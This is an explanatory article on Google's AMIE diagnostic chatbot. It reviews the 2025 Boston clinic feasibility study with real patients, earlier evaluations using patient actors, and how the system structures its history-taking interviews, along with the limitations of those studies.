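# Google's AMIE Chatbot in a Primary Care Clinic: The Study of Pre-Visit Interviews with Real Patients

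## What Google and a Boston hospital tested

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is Google's research chatbot for medical conversations. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text to produce text. In 2025, AMIE interviewed 100 adult patients of a Boston primary care practice by text chat, up to five days before their appointments, while a physician watched each chat live. Until then, Google had tested AMIE on actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports how the chats went and how AMIE's suggested diagnoses compared with the patients' charts eight weeks later.

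### A clinic visit with AMIE in it

At the Boston practice, an "urgent care visit" is a prompt primary care appointment for a new complaint, such as a sore throat or a painful knee, that clinic staff have already judged not to be an emergency. It can take place in person or remotely. The patient sees whichever primary care provider (PCP) has an opening, who may not be their regular doctor. The PCP could be an attending physician (fully qualified), a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) or a nurse practitioner.

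On the day of the chat, the patient joins a video call from a laptop or desktop computer, shares the screen and starts typing. A physician, called the AI supervisor, watches with camera and microphone off and can interrupt at any point. AMIE takes a history by asking when the trouble began, what makes it worse, which medicines the patient takes and what illnesses the patient has had before. It then presents a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. For a sore throat, a viral infection might come first and a streptococcal one second. If the patient asks, AMIE also suggests next steps to raise at the appointment. Afterwards, the supervisor discusses the chat with the patient and corrects any mistakes.

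Research staff then emailed the PCP the transcript and an automatic summary, including the possible diagnoses. The patient kept the appointment, and the PCP decided what to do. AMIE also wrote a management plan of proposed tests, treatments and follow-up for each patient, but neither the patient nor the PCP saw it. The researchers stored it so that physicians could later grade it against the PCP's plan.

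### Why a clinic would want the interview done beforehand

Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care physicians in virtually every country, with heavier workloads, an aging population and rising burnout among those who remain. In an opinion piece, *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, Campbell (2026) puts a visit at 18 minutes and blames government bureaucracy for how short it is. The doctor has to take the history, examine the patient, explain the findings and make a plan in that time. Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which physicians interrupted patients within seconds and frequently missed key parts of the history. If the patient does an interview at home days earlier, the clinician only needs time to read it.

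The idea of questioning patients before a visit is much older than LLMs. The Cornell Medical Index, a 1949 questionnaire, collected relevant information that physicians had missed when questioning patients themselves. An LLM can also base its next question on the patient's last answer, whereas a paper form has the same questions for everyone.

Google Research says its work with the hospital aims to reduce the burden of taking a history before the visit and to flag urgent symptoms. The 2025 study is mainly relevant to the first aim. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies before the chats began, and no participant went on to emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognize a real patient who needed it.

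### The practice, the approvals and the outcomes

The practice, Healthcare Associates, belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston. It has about 40,000 patients, 56 attending physicians, 110 residents and 15 nurse practitioners. Because it is a teaching practice, some of the clinicians whose work the study compared with AMIE's were trainees, although an attending oversaw each resident's final plan. The study ran there from April to November 2025.

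The hospital's Committee on Clinical Investigations, its ethics board for research on people, approved the protocol. The researchers registered the study in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the US government, under the number NCT06911398. Registration publicly records the main outcomes a team plans to measure, so readers can tell which findings it set out to look for. Patients gave written consent. The PCPs were also research subjects, and each received an information sheet as part of the consent procedure.

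Brodeur and colleagues call their design a prospective, single-arm feasibility study. "Prospective" means that they enrolled patients first and then followed what happened, instead of using old records. "Single-arm" means that every participant chatted with AMIE and no second group went straight to the appointment. A feasibility study is a small study that tests whether something can be done at all, in this case whether AMIE can be used in a working clinic with real patients. The design can show whether chats break down or supervisors have to step in, but not whether the visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Google researchers Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, where they write that without a controlled comparison the study supports no quantitative claim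 about efficacy.

The study had three registered primary outcomes:

- the number and type of chats that the AI supervisors cut off;
- the quality of AMIE's conversation, as rated by the patients and by eight physicians, the clinical evaluators, who read the chats later;
- the experience of patients and PCPs, from surveys that patients filled in before and after the chat and that both groups filled in after the appointment.

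The secondary outcomes covered interviews with patients, PCPs and supervisors, and what the researchers call clinical reasoning. To assess clinical reasoning, they measured AMIE's diagnostic accuracy, or how often its differential diagnosis contained the final diagnosis, which a panel of three internists determined from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. The clinical evaluators also graded the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the PCP without knowing which was which. Exploratory analyses included whether AMIE's performance differed when a laboratory test or scan had confirmed the final diagnosis.

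The diagnostic figures, which attracted much of the attention, come from the secondary outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues chose the target of 100 chats because the clinic could supply that many patients and because earlier AMIE studies with actors had been of similar size. They did not calculate how many chats they would need to detect a difference between AMIE and the PCPs, and a finding of "no significant difference" in a sample this small does not rule out a real one. None of the primary or secondary outcomes measured whether patients recovered sooner or how many minutes the clinic saved.

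### From preprint to *The Lancet*

The paper first appeared on 9 March 2026 as a preprint, a manuscript made public before a journal's reviewers have assessed it. Two days later, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam called the study "first-of-its-kind" in a post on the Google Research site. Other chatbots had already talked with real patients on advice lines, in telehealth services and ahead of specialist appointments, so the preprint's claim to be first is narrow. Brodeur and colleagues claim the first prospective evaluation of an LLM conducting a text-based urgent care visit while a dedicated safety physician supervises in real time.

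*The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, and Google announced it on 8 October. Its conclusion is more cautious than the preprint's. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that their work "demonstrates the initial feasibility, safety, and user acceptance" of such chatbots with actual patients. In the journal version, as quoted in Hits Radio's British news report *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, they claimed only "the initial feasibility" and treated the safety of the conversations as one measure of it. The researchers, quoted in the same report, also stated that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

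Some of the numbers also differ between the preprint and the journal article. The preprint's abstract reports 100 patients, while accounts of the journal article usually report 98. Both are correct, because 100 people finished the chat and two of them did not go on to their appointments. The difference in the count of supervisors' corrections is more substantial. In the preprint, supervisors commented to patients about the chat on three occasions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the journal version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

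Google's own announcement was the least cautious account. Its title, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), names a benefit that the study could not test because it had no comparison group. The closest support in the preprint comes from interviews in which PCPs said they built rapport more quickly with patients who had used AMIE.

Journalists in several countries covered the study, and many were warier. Live Well News put the missing comparison group, the single hospital and Google's funding directly under its headline. In Brazil, Fraga (2026) said in the headline of *Google testa chatbot médico em pacientes reais* that trust was still a problem. The title of Zazoom's *L’AI visita i pazienti prima del medico e lo aiuta nella diagnosi* (2026), copied from the Italian site gazzetta.it, can be read as saying that the AI examines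 patients before the doctor does, which AMIE could not do because it had only the text of the chat. As late as 20 November, the Lebanese site Libnanews stressed in *AMIE* (2026) that the study had not shown the system to be effective on its own.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, the professional body for Britain's family doctors, told Hits Radio that research with real patients was welcome because much of the earlier evidence came from simulated cases. But this study was small and took place in one American practice. Because a doctor supervised every chat and spoke to the patient afterwards, Tzortziou Brown said, the results could not show how safe or useful the chatbot would be with less oversight. Tzortziou Brown wants larger, independent studies that compare tools like AMIE with current care before the National Health Service adopts them.

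### Who paid, and who did the work

Either Alphabet, Google's parent company, or one of its subsidiaries funded this study of Google's own chatbot, and the authors who work for Alphabet may own its stock. Of the 48 authors on the preprint, 32 list only Google Research or Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as their affiliation. Another 15 list only hospitals or Harvard Medical School. The remaining author, Adam Rodman, lists both Beth Israel Deaconess and Google Research, and was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period.

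Rodman helped produce the accuracy figures, as one of the three internists who settled each patient's final diagnosis and one of the two physicians who then judged whether AMIE's list contained it. The panel members did not see AMIE's output while they worked out the final diagnoses. The later judging was not blinded, since the two raters read AMIE's lists and transcripts alongside the final diagnosis. The second rater, Jacob Koshy, lists only the hospital as an affiliation. The two scored separately before they discussed their disagreements.

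The eight clinical evaluators are also among the paper's authors. Some of them served as AI supervisors too, although nobody rated the quality of a chat they had supervised. This is not unusual for a first trial of a company's own system, and hospital staff, not Google employees, supervised the patients and removed identifying details from the transcripts before Google received them. But outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because Google has not released AMIE's code or prompts, citing, among other reasons, the risk of unmonitored medical use.

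### The main results

The AI supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats on safety grounds. AMIE's differential diagnosis contained the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analyzed, and its first suggestion was correct in 56%. The clinical evaluators rated the diagnoses and management plans of AMIE and the PCPs as similar in overall quality, but found the PCPs' plans more practical and cost-effective. Patients viewed AI more favorably after the chat than before. PCPs who had read the transcript or summary found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits.

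## Testing AMIE on patient actors, 2024 to 2026

Google has tested AMIE on patient actors, who play a patient from a script. These tests copy the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to assess students. Google has continued them since the clinic study, most recently over live video.

### How the simulated examination works

In a medical school's OSCE, students move through a series of stations, often eight to twelve. At each one, an actor presents a complaint, and the student has a fixed time for a task such as taking a history or making a diagnosis. An examiner watches and marks the student against a checklist.

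Google's version runs online. An OSCE laboratory writes a scenario pack for each case, with the patient's symptoms, history and correct diagnosis. In the usual design, an actor plays the case once with AMIE and once with a PCP, in random order, without knowing which is which. AMIE and the PCP each then write a differential diagnosis and a management plan. Physicians who took no part in the conversation score both. Nobody tells these raters whose work they are reading, but they have the scenario pack and so know the correct diagnosis. One sample pack, for a patient who is coughing up blood, lists the tests the examiner should expect, which are a chest X-ray, a CT scan, a camera examination of the airways and a breathing test.

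With patient actors, AMIE and a doctor can each interview the same patient from scratch, which would be hard to arrange in a clinic. No one is harmed if either misses a heart attack. Every case also has an agreed diagnosis, whereas a real patient's symptoms may clear up before anyone finds the cause.

### Diagnosis by text chat

Tu, Palepu and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), with 149 scenarios, 20 actors and 20 PCPs from Canada and India. One specialist scored each case. AMIE did significantly better than the PCPs on 28 of the 32 criteria that specialists scored and 24 of the 26 that actors scored.

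For the version of *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* that *Nature* published in April 2025, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had three specialists score each case. The team also added ten scenarios in which the patient had no new worrying diagnosis, such as one where constipation had already cleared up. Across 159 scenarios, AMIE scored higher than the PCPs on 30 of 32 specialist criteria and 25 of 26 actor criteria. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the PCPs made things up, or in whether they correctly advised the patient to see someone in person or by video.

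AMIE also named the right diagnosis more often than the PCPs, whether the specialists counted only the first entry on each list or up to ten. AMIE had an advantage on the longer lists because it listed ten conditions and the PCPs only about five on average, but that cannot explain its lead on the first entry.

To find out where AMIE's lead came from, Tu and colleagues had it make diagnoses from the PCPs' transcripts as well as from its own. An automated grader found AMIE about equally accurate with either, and more accurate than the PCPs who had held the conversations. AMIE was therefore about as good as the PCPs at collecting information and better at interpreting it. In the Boston study, AMIE mainly collected information for a clinician to interpret, so this suggests that its histories would be at best about as useful to a clinic as those a PCP would get by typing.

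The study's main weakness is that the consultations were typed. Doctors rarely hold a whole consultation in a chat window, and these PCPs had only two practice sessions, while Google had trained AMIE for this task. AMIE's replies were also much longer than the PCPs', which the actors and specialists may have taken as a sign of care. Its style was distinctive enough that some raters may have guessed which replies were AMIE's.

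The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest because that version of AMIE ran on PaLM 2, an older Google model, and every later version runs on Gemini.

### Follow-up visits, images and documents

Each case in the first study was a single conversation, but much of primary care involves checking whether a treatment worked and changing it if it did not. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended each case to three visits. At the second and third visits, the actor reported how the symptoms had changed and supplied new test results. The study used 100 scenarios and 21 PCPs, and three of the 30 specialists who took part rated each case. AMIE and the PCPs could consult the same library of 627 clinical guidelines, most of them from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The paper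 appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in June 2026.

The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the PCPs. At the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The gaps were widest in precision. At the first visit, the specialists found AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough in 96% of cases and the PCPs' in 62%. A precise recommendation names, for example, the antibiotic, the dose and how long to take it, instead of only telling the patient to take an antibiotic.

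Some of that gap may exist because the PCPs had to type their plans as free text. In a clinic, ordering software fills in standard doses and a pharmacist checks the prescription. Liévin and colleagues expect that such software would help AMIE too. The specialists also marked the PCPs partly on how well they followed British guidelines, although the PCPs worked in Canada and India. But the schedule probably helped the PCPs, because visits that the script placed weeks or months apart took place only a day or two apart, leaving them little time to forget the patient.

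The more serious weakness is that the researchers designed every case to have a definitive answer. A real plan also has to suit the patient's budget, other illnesses and willingness to come back. In Boston, AMIE's plans were worse than the PCPs' on practicality and cost.

Liévin and colleagues also gave AMIE and a separate group of PCPs a written test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. With reference material available, AMIE answered 58% of the harder questions correctly and the PCPs 48%. Newer general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, scored about as well as AMIE, which ran on the older Gemini 1.5 Flash for this study. By the time the study was published, some of what had set AMIE apart in early 2025 was therefore common among LLMs.

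In both of these studies AMIE could use only text, so a patient with a rash had to describe it. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that can ask for a picture and interpret it. The researchers wrote 105 scenarios based on skin photographs, electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and clinical documents such as laboratory reports. For half of the ECG and document cases, they used a smartphone to photograph the image on a computer screen, to imitate the poor-quality images that patients send.

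Each scenario produced one chat with AMIE and one with a PCP, for a total of 210 chats. Nineteen PCPs took part. The number of actors was 20 according to the paper's methods section and 25 according to its abstract. Three specialists from a pool of 18 dermatologists, cardiologists and internists scored each chat. AMIE did better than the PCPs on seven of nine criteria for handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other criteria, including diagnostic accuracy.

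The researchers took real people's skin photographs and ECGs from public collections and then wrote histories to go with them, so a history may not match what happened to the person the image came from. They deliberately chose images with ambiguous diagnostic labels, so that neither the image nor the history would be enough alone. The "right answer" in these cases therefore depends partly on a history the researchers wrote to fit it. The version of AMIE in the Boston clinic used only text, so the clinic study does not show whether AMIE's ability to interpret images holds up with patients' own photographs.

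### Advice that waits for a physician's approval

All these versions told the actor what might be wrong. In many countries only a licensed professional may give a patient an individual diagnosis or treatment plan. In July 2025 Google published *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues), a test of a version that leaves both to a physician, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE. It takes the patient's history, and a second program checks each message for medical advice before the patient sees it. Afterwards g-AMIE writes a note for an overseeing physician, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit all of it, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient. Nobody has to watch the chat live, so the physician can do this at any convenient time.

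Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career PCPs, and once with one of ten nurse practitioners or ten physician assistants, clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Twenty PCPs with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them.

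g-AMIE kept to the rule in 90% of its chats, which means that it gave some individual advice in six of the 60. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about as well, at 92%, but the PCPs managed only 72%. g-AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the PCPs, according to an automated grader. It was less thorough on warning signs. Each scenario listed ten "red flag" symptoms to ask about, and g-AMIE covered only 64% of them, although both human groups covered fewer.

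Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text chat. The consultation times came from the first AMIE study, where the doctors were typing, so the comparison does not show how much time a clinic would save compared with ordinary visits.

The overseeing physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 22% of cases and better in only about 7%. Independent raters thought the physicians had made the right decision about what to send the patient in just half of the g-AMIE cases, though this was still more than for either human group. A physician's signature on an AI-written note is therefore weak evidence that the physician caught its mistakes.

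Vedadi and colleagues say that their design probably underestimates clinicians. Doctors do not normally take a history while avoiding any hint of what they think, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done better than the PCPs because they were more used to this sort of interview. The Boston study, which was already under way when this work appeared, instead had a physician watch each chat live as a safeguard.

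### Live video

The typing problem remained until August 2026, five months after the preprint of the clinic study. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, tested a version of AMIE that speaks and watches the patient through a camera. One part holds the conversation, a second plans what to ask, and a third keeps a running list of what the system has seen and heard. It replies in 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 21 seconds for an earlier prototype.

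Fifteen actors played 100 scenarios with this version, with a text-only AMIE and with one of ten PCPs on a video call. Another 20 PCPs scored the results. AMIE on video listed the right diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the PCPs. The right diagnosis was among the first three in 98% of cases for AMIE and 90% for the PCPs, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. On checklists written for each case, AMIE earned 83% of the points and the PCPs 68%. Consultations with either took about nine minutes.

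Much of AMIE's lead came from the physical examination. A doctor on a video call can ask patients to press on their own abdomen or raise both arms, but these PCPs often just asked questions. They earned 47% of the points for observation and examination, compared with AMIE's 74%. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the PCPs were following habits from the clinic, where they would examine patients by hand. They caution that nobody knows how many of the extra maneuvers a patient needs.

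The PCPs could see and hear the patient, so the study removed the largest handicap of the earlier comparisons. It added a smaller one by having the PCPs turn their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face. Actors still tended to prefer the PCPs for building rapport, although the difference was not significant. Blinding was imperfect because AMIE's voice sounds synthetic.

The choice of cases probably matters more, because the researchers could use only conditions an actor can imitate, which excluded rashes, for instance. In separate automated tests on video and audio clips, AMIE scored 24% on recognizing tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes. During one consultation, it did not notice that the actor was moving the wrong knee. Google's announcement, Palepu and Schaekermann's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (2026),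 uses the phrase "expert-level performance" but specifies that the consultations were simulated.

The text-only AMIE diagnosed about as accurately as the version with a camera. This is mildly reassuring about the text chats in Boston, but Nagda and colleagues wrote no cases that were impossible to solve by text. They also suspect that AMIE is nearing the maximum score on such scenarios. If so, further good results with patient actors will show little about how much AMIE is improving.

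### Why success with actors may not carry over to patients

These studies are good evidence that AMIE can diagnose a cooperative patient with a well-defined problem at least as accurately as the PCPs who took part. Real patients are often less cooperative, and their problems are often less well defined.

In the first study, the actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who knew what a doctor needs to hear. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that these actors may have described their symptoms in more detail and better order than patients usually do. In the study with images, the script stayed on the actor's screen throughout the chat. Without a script, a real patient may forget when the pain began or mention the most important symptom last.

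Tu and colleagues also tested AMIE on patients simulated by LLMs. AMIE coped with many personalities, but its diagnoses were less accurate when the simulated patient had poor English literacy. Although this was only a simulation, it suggests that a typed interview may work worst for people who already find it hard to explain themselves to a doctor.

Actors also lack the anxiety of real patients, since an actor pretending to have chest pain has nothing to fear from the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues point out that worried patients may press for a diagnosis and that an AI trained to be helpful may give one. Their scripts told the actors to ask for a diagnosis, but an actor can do that without being frightened.

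The actors in the text studies did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. This blinding made the comparison fairer but the test less realistic, because a clinic's patients would know. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which patients who believed they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than those who believed they were talking to a physician. If that is common, AMIE's scores with the actors are higher than they would be with real patients.

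The mix of cases is also unrealistic. Nearly all the scenarios in the first study described someone with a disease, but Tu and colleagues note that primary care assessments mostly rule disease out. A chatbot that always finds something wrong could do well on these cases but send healthy people for unnecessary tests in a real clinic.

There are reasons to expect some of AMIE's performance with actors to carry over to real patients. Licensing bodies around the world use OSCEs to decide whether doctors are fit to practice, so they evidently think skill with actors is some evidence of skill with patients. Liévin and colleagues also made some of the scripts difficult by including patients who had several diseases at once or did not tell the whole truth. But examiners can assume, as they can't with an LLM, that a medical student has met frightened and confused people outside the examination room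 and knows roughly how to talk to them, so a good OSCE result is weaker evidence of AMIE's skill with patients than of a student's.

The Boston study closed several of these gaps. The patients had real complaints, described them in their own words and knew they were writing to an AI. The correct diagnosis came from their charts instead of a scenario pack, and the PCPs did not have to type their consultations.

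AMIE's first suggestion was correct in 56% of the Boston cases, compared with 82% for g-AMIE and 91% for the video version, both tested with actors. The versions, cases and scoring all differed, so the gap does not measure how much testing with actors inflates AMIE's accuracy. It is still a good reason not to use accuracy with actors to predict accuracy in a clinic.

The clinic study also cannot replace the even comparison that the actor studies attempted, because the Boston PCPs had an advantage over AMIE rather than a handicap. They received AMIE's transcript, could consult the patient's electronic health record (EHR), and could examine patients who came in person. Every participant managed to join a video call on a computer and type, so the study does not show how AMIE would do with people who struggle with either. Each patient had one chat, so the three-visit results remain untested in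 the clinic. The arrangement in which a physician approves the advice afterwards is also untested there. Google now plans a nationwide randomized study in virtual care, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* lists the work with patient actors among the study's foundations.

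## Building the interviewer: how AMIE takes a history

Google uses the name AMIE for a series of systems, and the one that interviewed the Boston patients is not identical to any version Google tested on actors. Some versions do not take histories. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, AMIE wrote reports on real heart patients from their clinical notes and test results. It searched the web and criticized its own drafts, and general cardiologists could then question it about the report. The clinic version is closer to the one that Saab and colleagues built to interpret patients' photographs and documents. Brodeur and colleagues kept that system's interviewing method but used a newer model and limited the interviews to text.

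### A general model with detailed instructions

The clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM. Brodeur and colleagues guided its medical interviewing with prompts, which are written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation, and with a program that chose which prompt to send next. They also turned on Gemini's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. They did not fine-tune the model, or train it further, on medical examples. The original AMIE, by contrast, had learned to hold consultations partly through self-play, in which a model practices on conversations with itself.

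An unmodified model is easy to replace when a better or faster one appears, but AMIE also inherits the model's weaknesses. The training data for Gemini 2.5 Pro ended in January 2025, and the study began in April. This may explain why AMIE told one patient that the date of a past operation was in the future, which the supervisor corrected.

Brodeur and colleagues refined AMIE's prompts using extensive feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with patients simulated by an LLM. They say little about these simulations except that they resembled those in earlier AMIE work, which Saab and colleagues describe in detail. In Saab and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a scenario that specified what the patient would volunteer and what they would reveal only if asked. The scenario left out the diagnosis so that the simulated patient could not reveal it. The same model then played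 the patient, with instructions to answer truthfully in short, casual messages. Afterwards, it was given the correct diagnosis and graded the conversation on whether AMIE's list contained that diagnosis, how well AMIE had collected information, whether the plan was suitable and whether AMIE had made anything up.

Developers can use this setup to test a new prompt on many conversations before taking up a clinician's time. It is less useful for predicting how real patients will behave, because a simulated patient who always answers politely and truthfully is easy to interview. Saab and colleagues did vary the simulated patients' personalities, demographics and minor details of their histories, and AMIE's scores stayed about the same.

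The researchers also tested whether AMIE needed a separate program to manage the interview, or whether one good set of instructions would be enough. They ran simulated consultations with the full system and with the same model following only instructions for the relevant medical field. In cases based on clinical documents, the first diagnosis was correct 98% of the time with the full system and 89% with the simpler version. On one collection of skin photographs, the figures were 84% and 75%, and on electrocardiograms they were 28% and 20%. Made-up statements were rare with both, though sometimes slightly more common with the full system.

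These gains are probably real, but they may not apply to the clinic. Gemini 2.0 Flash played the doctor, the patient and the examiner, so the full system may have scored higher partly by producing text that this model tends to grade well. However, Saab and colleagues found that the automatic grades agreed well with those of human experts. The cases also all included an image or a document, which the clinic version could not use. Brodeur and colleagues do not report repeating the comparison using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a stronger model might need less help to keep an interview on course.

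### The notes behind the chat

While the patient sees an ordinary chat, AMIE keeps notes that its developers call its internal state. In the clinic version, these notes contained a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft management plan.

In Saab and colleagues' design, the summary is a structured record with fields for the main complaint and how it developed, the patient's age, sex and race, medicines, past illnesses, and family, social and travel history. It lists symptoms the patient has denied as well as those reported, since the absence of fever can matter as much as its presence. Gaps in the record are ranked by importance.

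When the patient sends a message, the program prompts the model to update the record. Once the first few exchanges have supplied some basic facts, it also prompts the model to revise the differential diagnosis, at a frequency developers can set. A separate prompt then has the model judge whether it has enough information to move on. If it doesn't, the model writes another question to fill a gap in the record or help distinguish between two possible diagnoses.

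The clinic version also gave each diagnosis a probability. The model wrote these numbers itself and did not calculate them from data on how common each disease is. Brodeur and colleagues found that the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

An LLM can reread the whole chat before every reply, but Saab and colleagues argue that also keeping explicit notes makes it more reliable at tracking what information is still missing and gives developers more control over the order of the conversation. The notes also leave a record that researchers can study afterwards.

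### Five phases of a consultation

Saab and colleagues divided the consultation into three phases, which Brodeur and colleagues expanded to five. Each phase has its own prompts and logic. The preprint does not give the exact rule for ending each phase, but in the earlier design the model itself assesses whether it has met the phase's goal.

AMIE begins with intake. It greets the patient, tries to establish rapport, and asks for basic details and the main complaint. Once it has these, it can start on the history.

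During history taking, AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and background, choosing questions based on what it currently suspects. In Saab and colleagues' system, this phase ends when the model judges that it could write a reasonable differential diagnosis.

In the third phase, diagnostic validation, AMIE looks for evidence for and against the conditions on that list before presenting it, especially answers that would distinguish one condition from another. Before moving on, it summarizes what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it, since a misread date or a forgotten symptom can still change the diagnosis. The phase ends when the model judges that the list has enough support.

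AMIE then delivers its assessment. Saab and colleagues had their system present five to ten conditions and explain which of the patient's answers pointed to each. In the clinic, AMIE presented the conditions with disclaimers, as possibilities to discuss with the PCP.

In the last phase, the wrap-up, AMIE checks the patient's understanding and answers questions. It can still revise its assessment if something new comes up, and the patient decides when to end the conversation.

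The weak point of this design is that the same model forms the diagnosis and determines when to stop the questions. If it settles on the wrong condition early, it may also end the interview too soon. Doctors make this mistake too, and call it premature closure. The summary in the third phase helps only if the patient notices that something is missing.

### An invented example

In this invented consultation, a 52-year-old man has booked an appointment about a dry cough that has lasted three weeks. He has told AMIE that he has no fever and has never smoked. AMIE asks whether he takes any medicines, and he replies that he started lisinopril, a common blood pressure pill, about five weeks ago. A dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril. The table shows how his answer might change AMIE's notes.

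| Part of the notes | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient summary | Man, 52; dry cough for three weeks; no fever; never smoked | Adds lisinopril, started five weeks ago |
| Working differential diagnosis | 1. Cough after a viral infection; 2. mucus dripping from the nose; 3. asthma | 1. Side effect of lisinopril; 2. cough after a viral infection; 3. mucus dripping from the nose; 4. asthma |
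| Missing information | Medicines; recent colds; wheezing | Swelling of the lips or face; recent colds; wheezing |
| Draft plan | Listen to the chest; consider an X-ray | Consider another blood pressure medicine; listen to the chest |

If he weren't taking the pill, AMIE might have asked about colds next. Instead, it first asks whether his lips or face have swollen, because lisinopril occasionally causes dangerous swelling. He says they haven't. AMIE then asks whether he had a cold before the cough began, which helps to distinguish between the two leading explanations. He didn't, so the pill remains the most likely cause.

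AMIE summarizes the story, and the man corrects it to say he started the pill four weeks ago, not five. The cough still began after the pill, so the correction doesn't change the diagnosis. AMIE tells him that the medicine is one possible cause and names the others. When he asks what to do, it suggests asking the PCP about a different medicine and advises him not to stop the pill on his own before then.

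### What the patient, the PCP and the researchers saw

Patients saw only the chat, PCPs received its transcript and summary, and the management plan went only to the researchers.

Brodeur and colleagues also saved AMIE's reasoning and the successive versions of its differential diagnosis. They withheld the reasoning from PCPs, mainly because it was too long to read before an appointment. PCPs could therefore see which questions AMIE had asked but not why.

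The chat and the management plan were not completely separate. Brodeur and colleagues write in one place that AMIE presented "management options to consider" and in another that patients and PCPs saw only the list of diagnoses. The difference is probably explained by their protocol, which had AMIE give next steps on request. But anything AMIE suggested in the chat would also have been in the transcript. In the invented case, the PCP would never see the draft plan but could still read AMIE's advice to ask about another medicine. Some of the PCPs' plans may therefore have included AMIE's ideas, which complicates any comparison with AMIE's own plans.

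### What AMIE had to do without

In the clinic, AMIE could not see, hear or examine patients. This probably mattered for many of the complaints. Of the 98 patients in the analysis, 13 had a final diagnosis of a skin lesion, rash or bite. Another 23 had joint, back or neck problems, for which a clinician would often want to press on the sore area or watch the patient move.

The restriction to text is most striking for the skin complaints, because Saab and colleagues' version of AMIE could already ask for a photograph and request another angle or better light. They also found that a picture with a conversation led to more accurate diagnoses than a picture alone, so the history contributes a good deal even to diagnosing skin conditions. But their comparison did not include a conversation without a picture, which is what the Boston patients had.

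AMIE also had no access to the EHR. It ran as a separate web application, so its only information about a patient's past was what the patient remembered and typed. If the man with the cough had forgotten his new pill, AMIE might have kept a viral infection at the top of its list, while a PCP could have found the prescription in the chart. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines to enter. A clinic would usually have much of that information on file.

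Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the missing context made AMIE consider more diagnoses, which made its plans less practical and less cost-effective than the PCPs'. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam also call those gaps "expected". This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because AMIE also produced longer lists of diagnoses than the PCPs in the first study with actors, where the PCPs had no records and could not examine anyone either. Some of the difference may therefore come from how AMIE makes diagnoses, and access to the EHR might not remove it.

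A simple design was practical for a first study because Google had tested text chats with actors more than any other format, and a separate application required no changes to the clinic's record system. The researchers see voice, video and access to records as possible additions.

Other teams can reproduce only part of the system. Google sells access to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Saab and colleagues have published the general method. But AMIE's prompts and code remain private, and the code depends on Google's internal software. The preprint includes two prompts, but they were used to rewrite AMIE's and the PCPs' diagnoses and plans in the same style before physicians graded them. The study followed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for LLM research, and its completed checklist marks settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies, as "not required". If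 another hospital built its own version and got worse results, it would be hard to tell whether differences in the patients or in the prompts were responsible.

### A different model after 50 chats

After 50 completed chats, AMIE's replies had become considerably slower because the research system lacked enough computing power. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model in the same family. AMIE's design probably made the delays worse, since a single reply can require separate requests to the model to update the notes, decide whether to continue and write the question.

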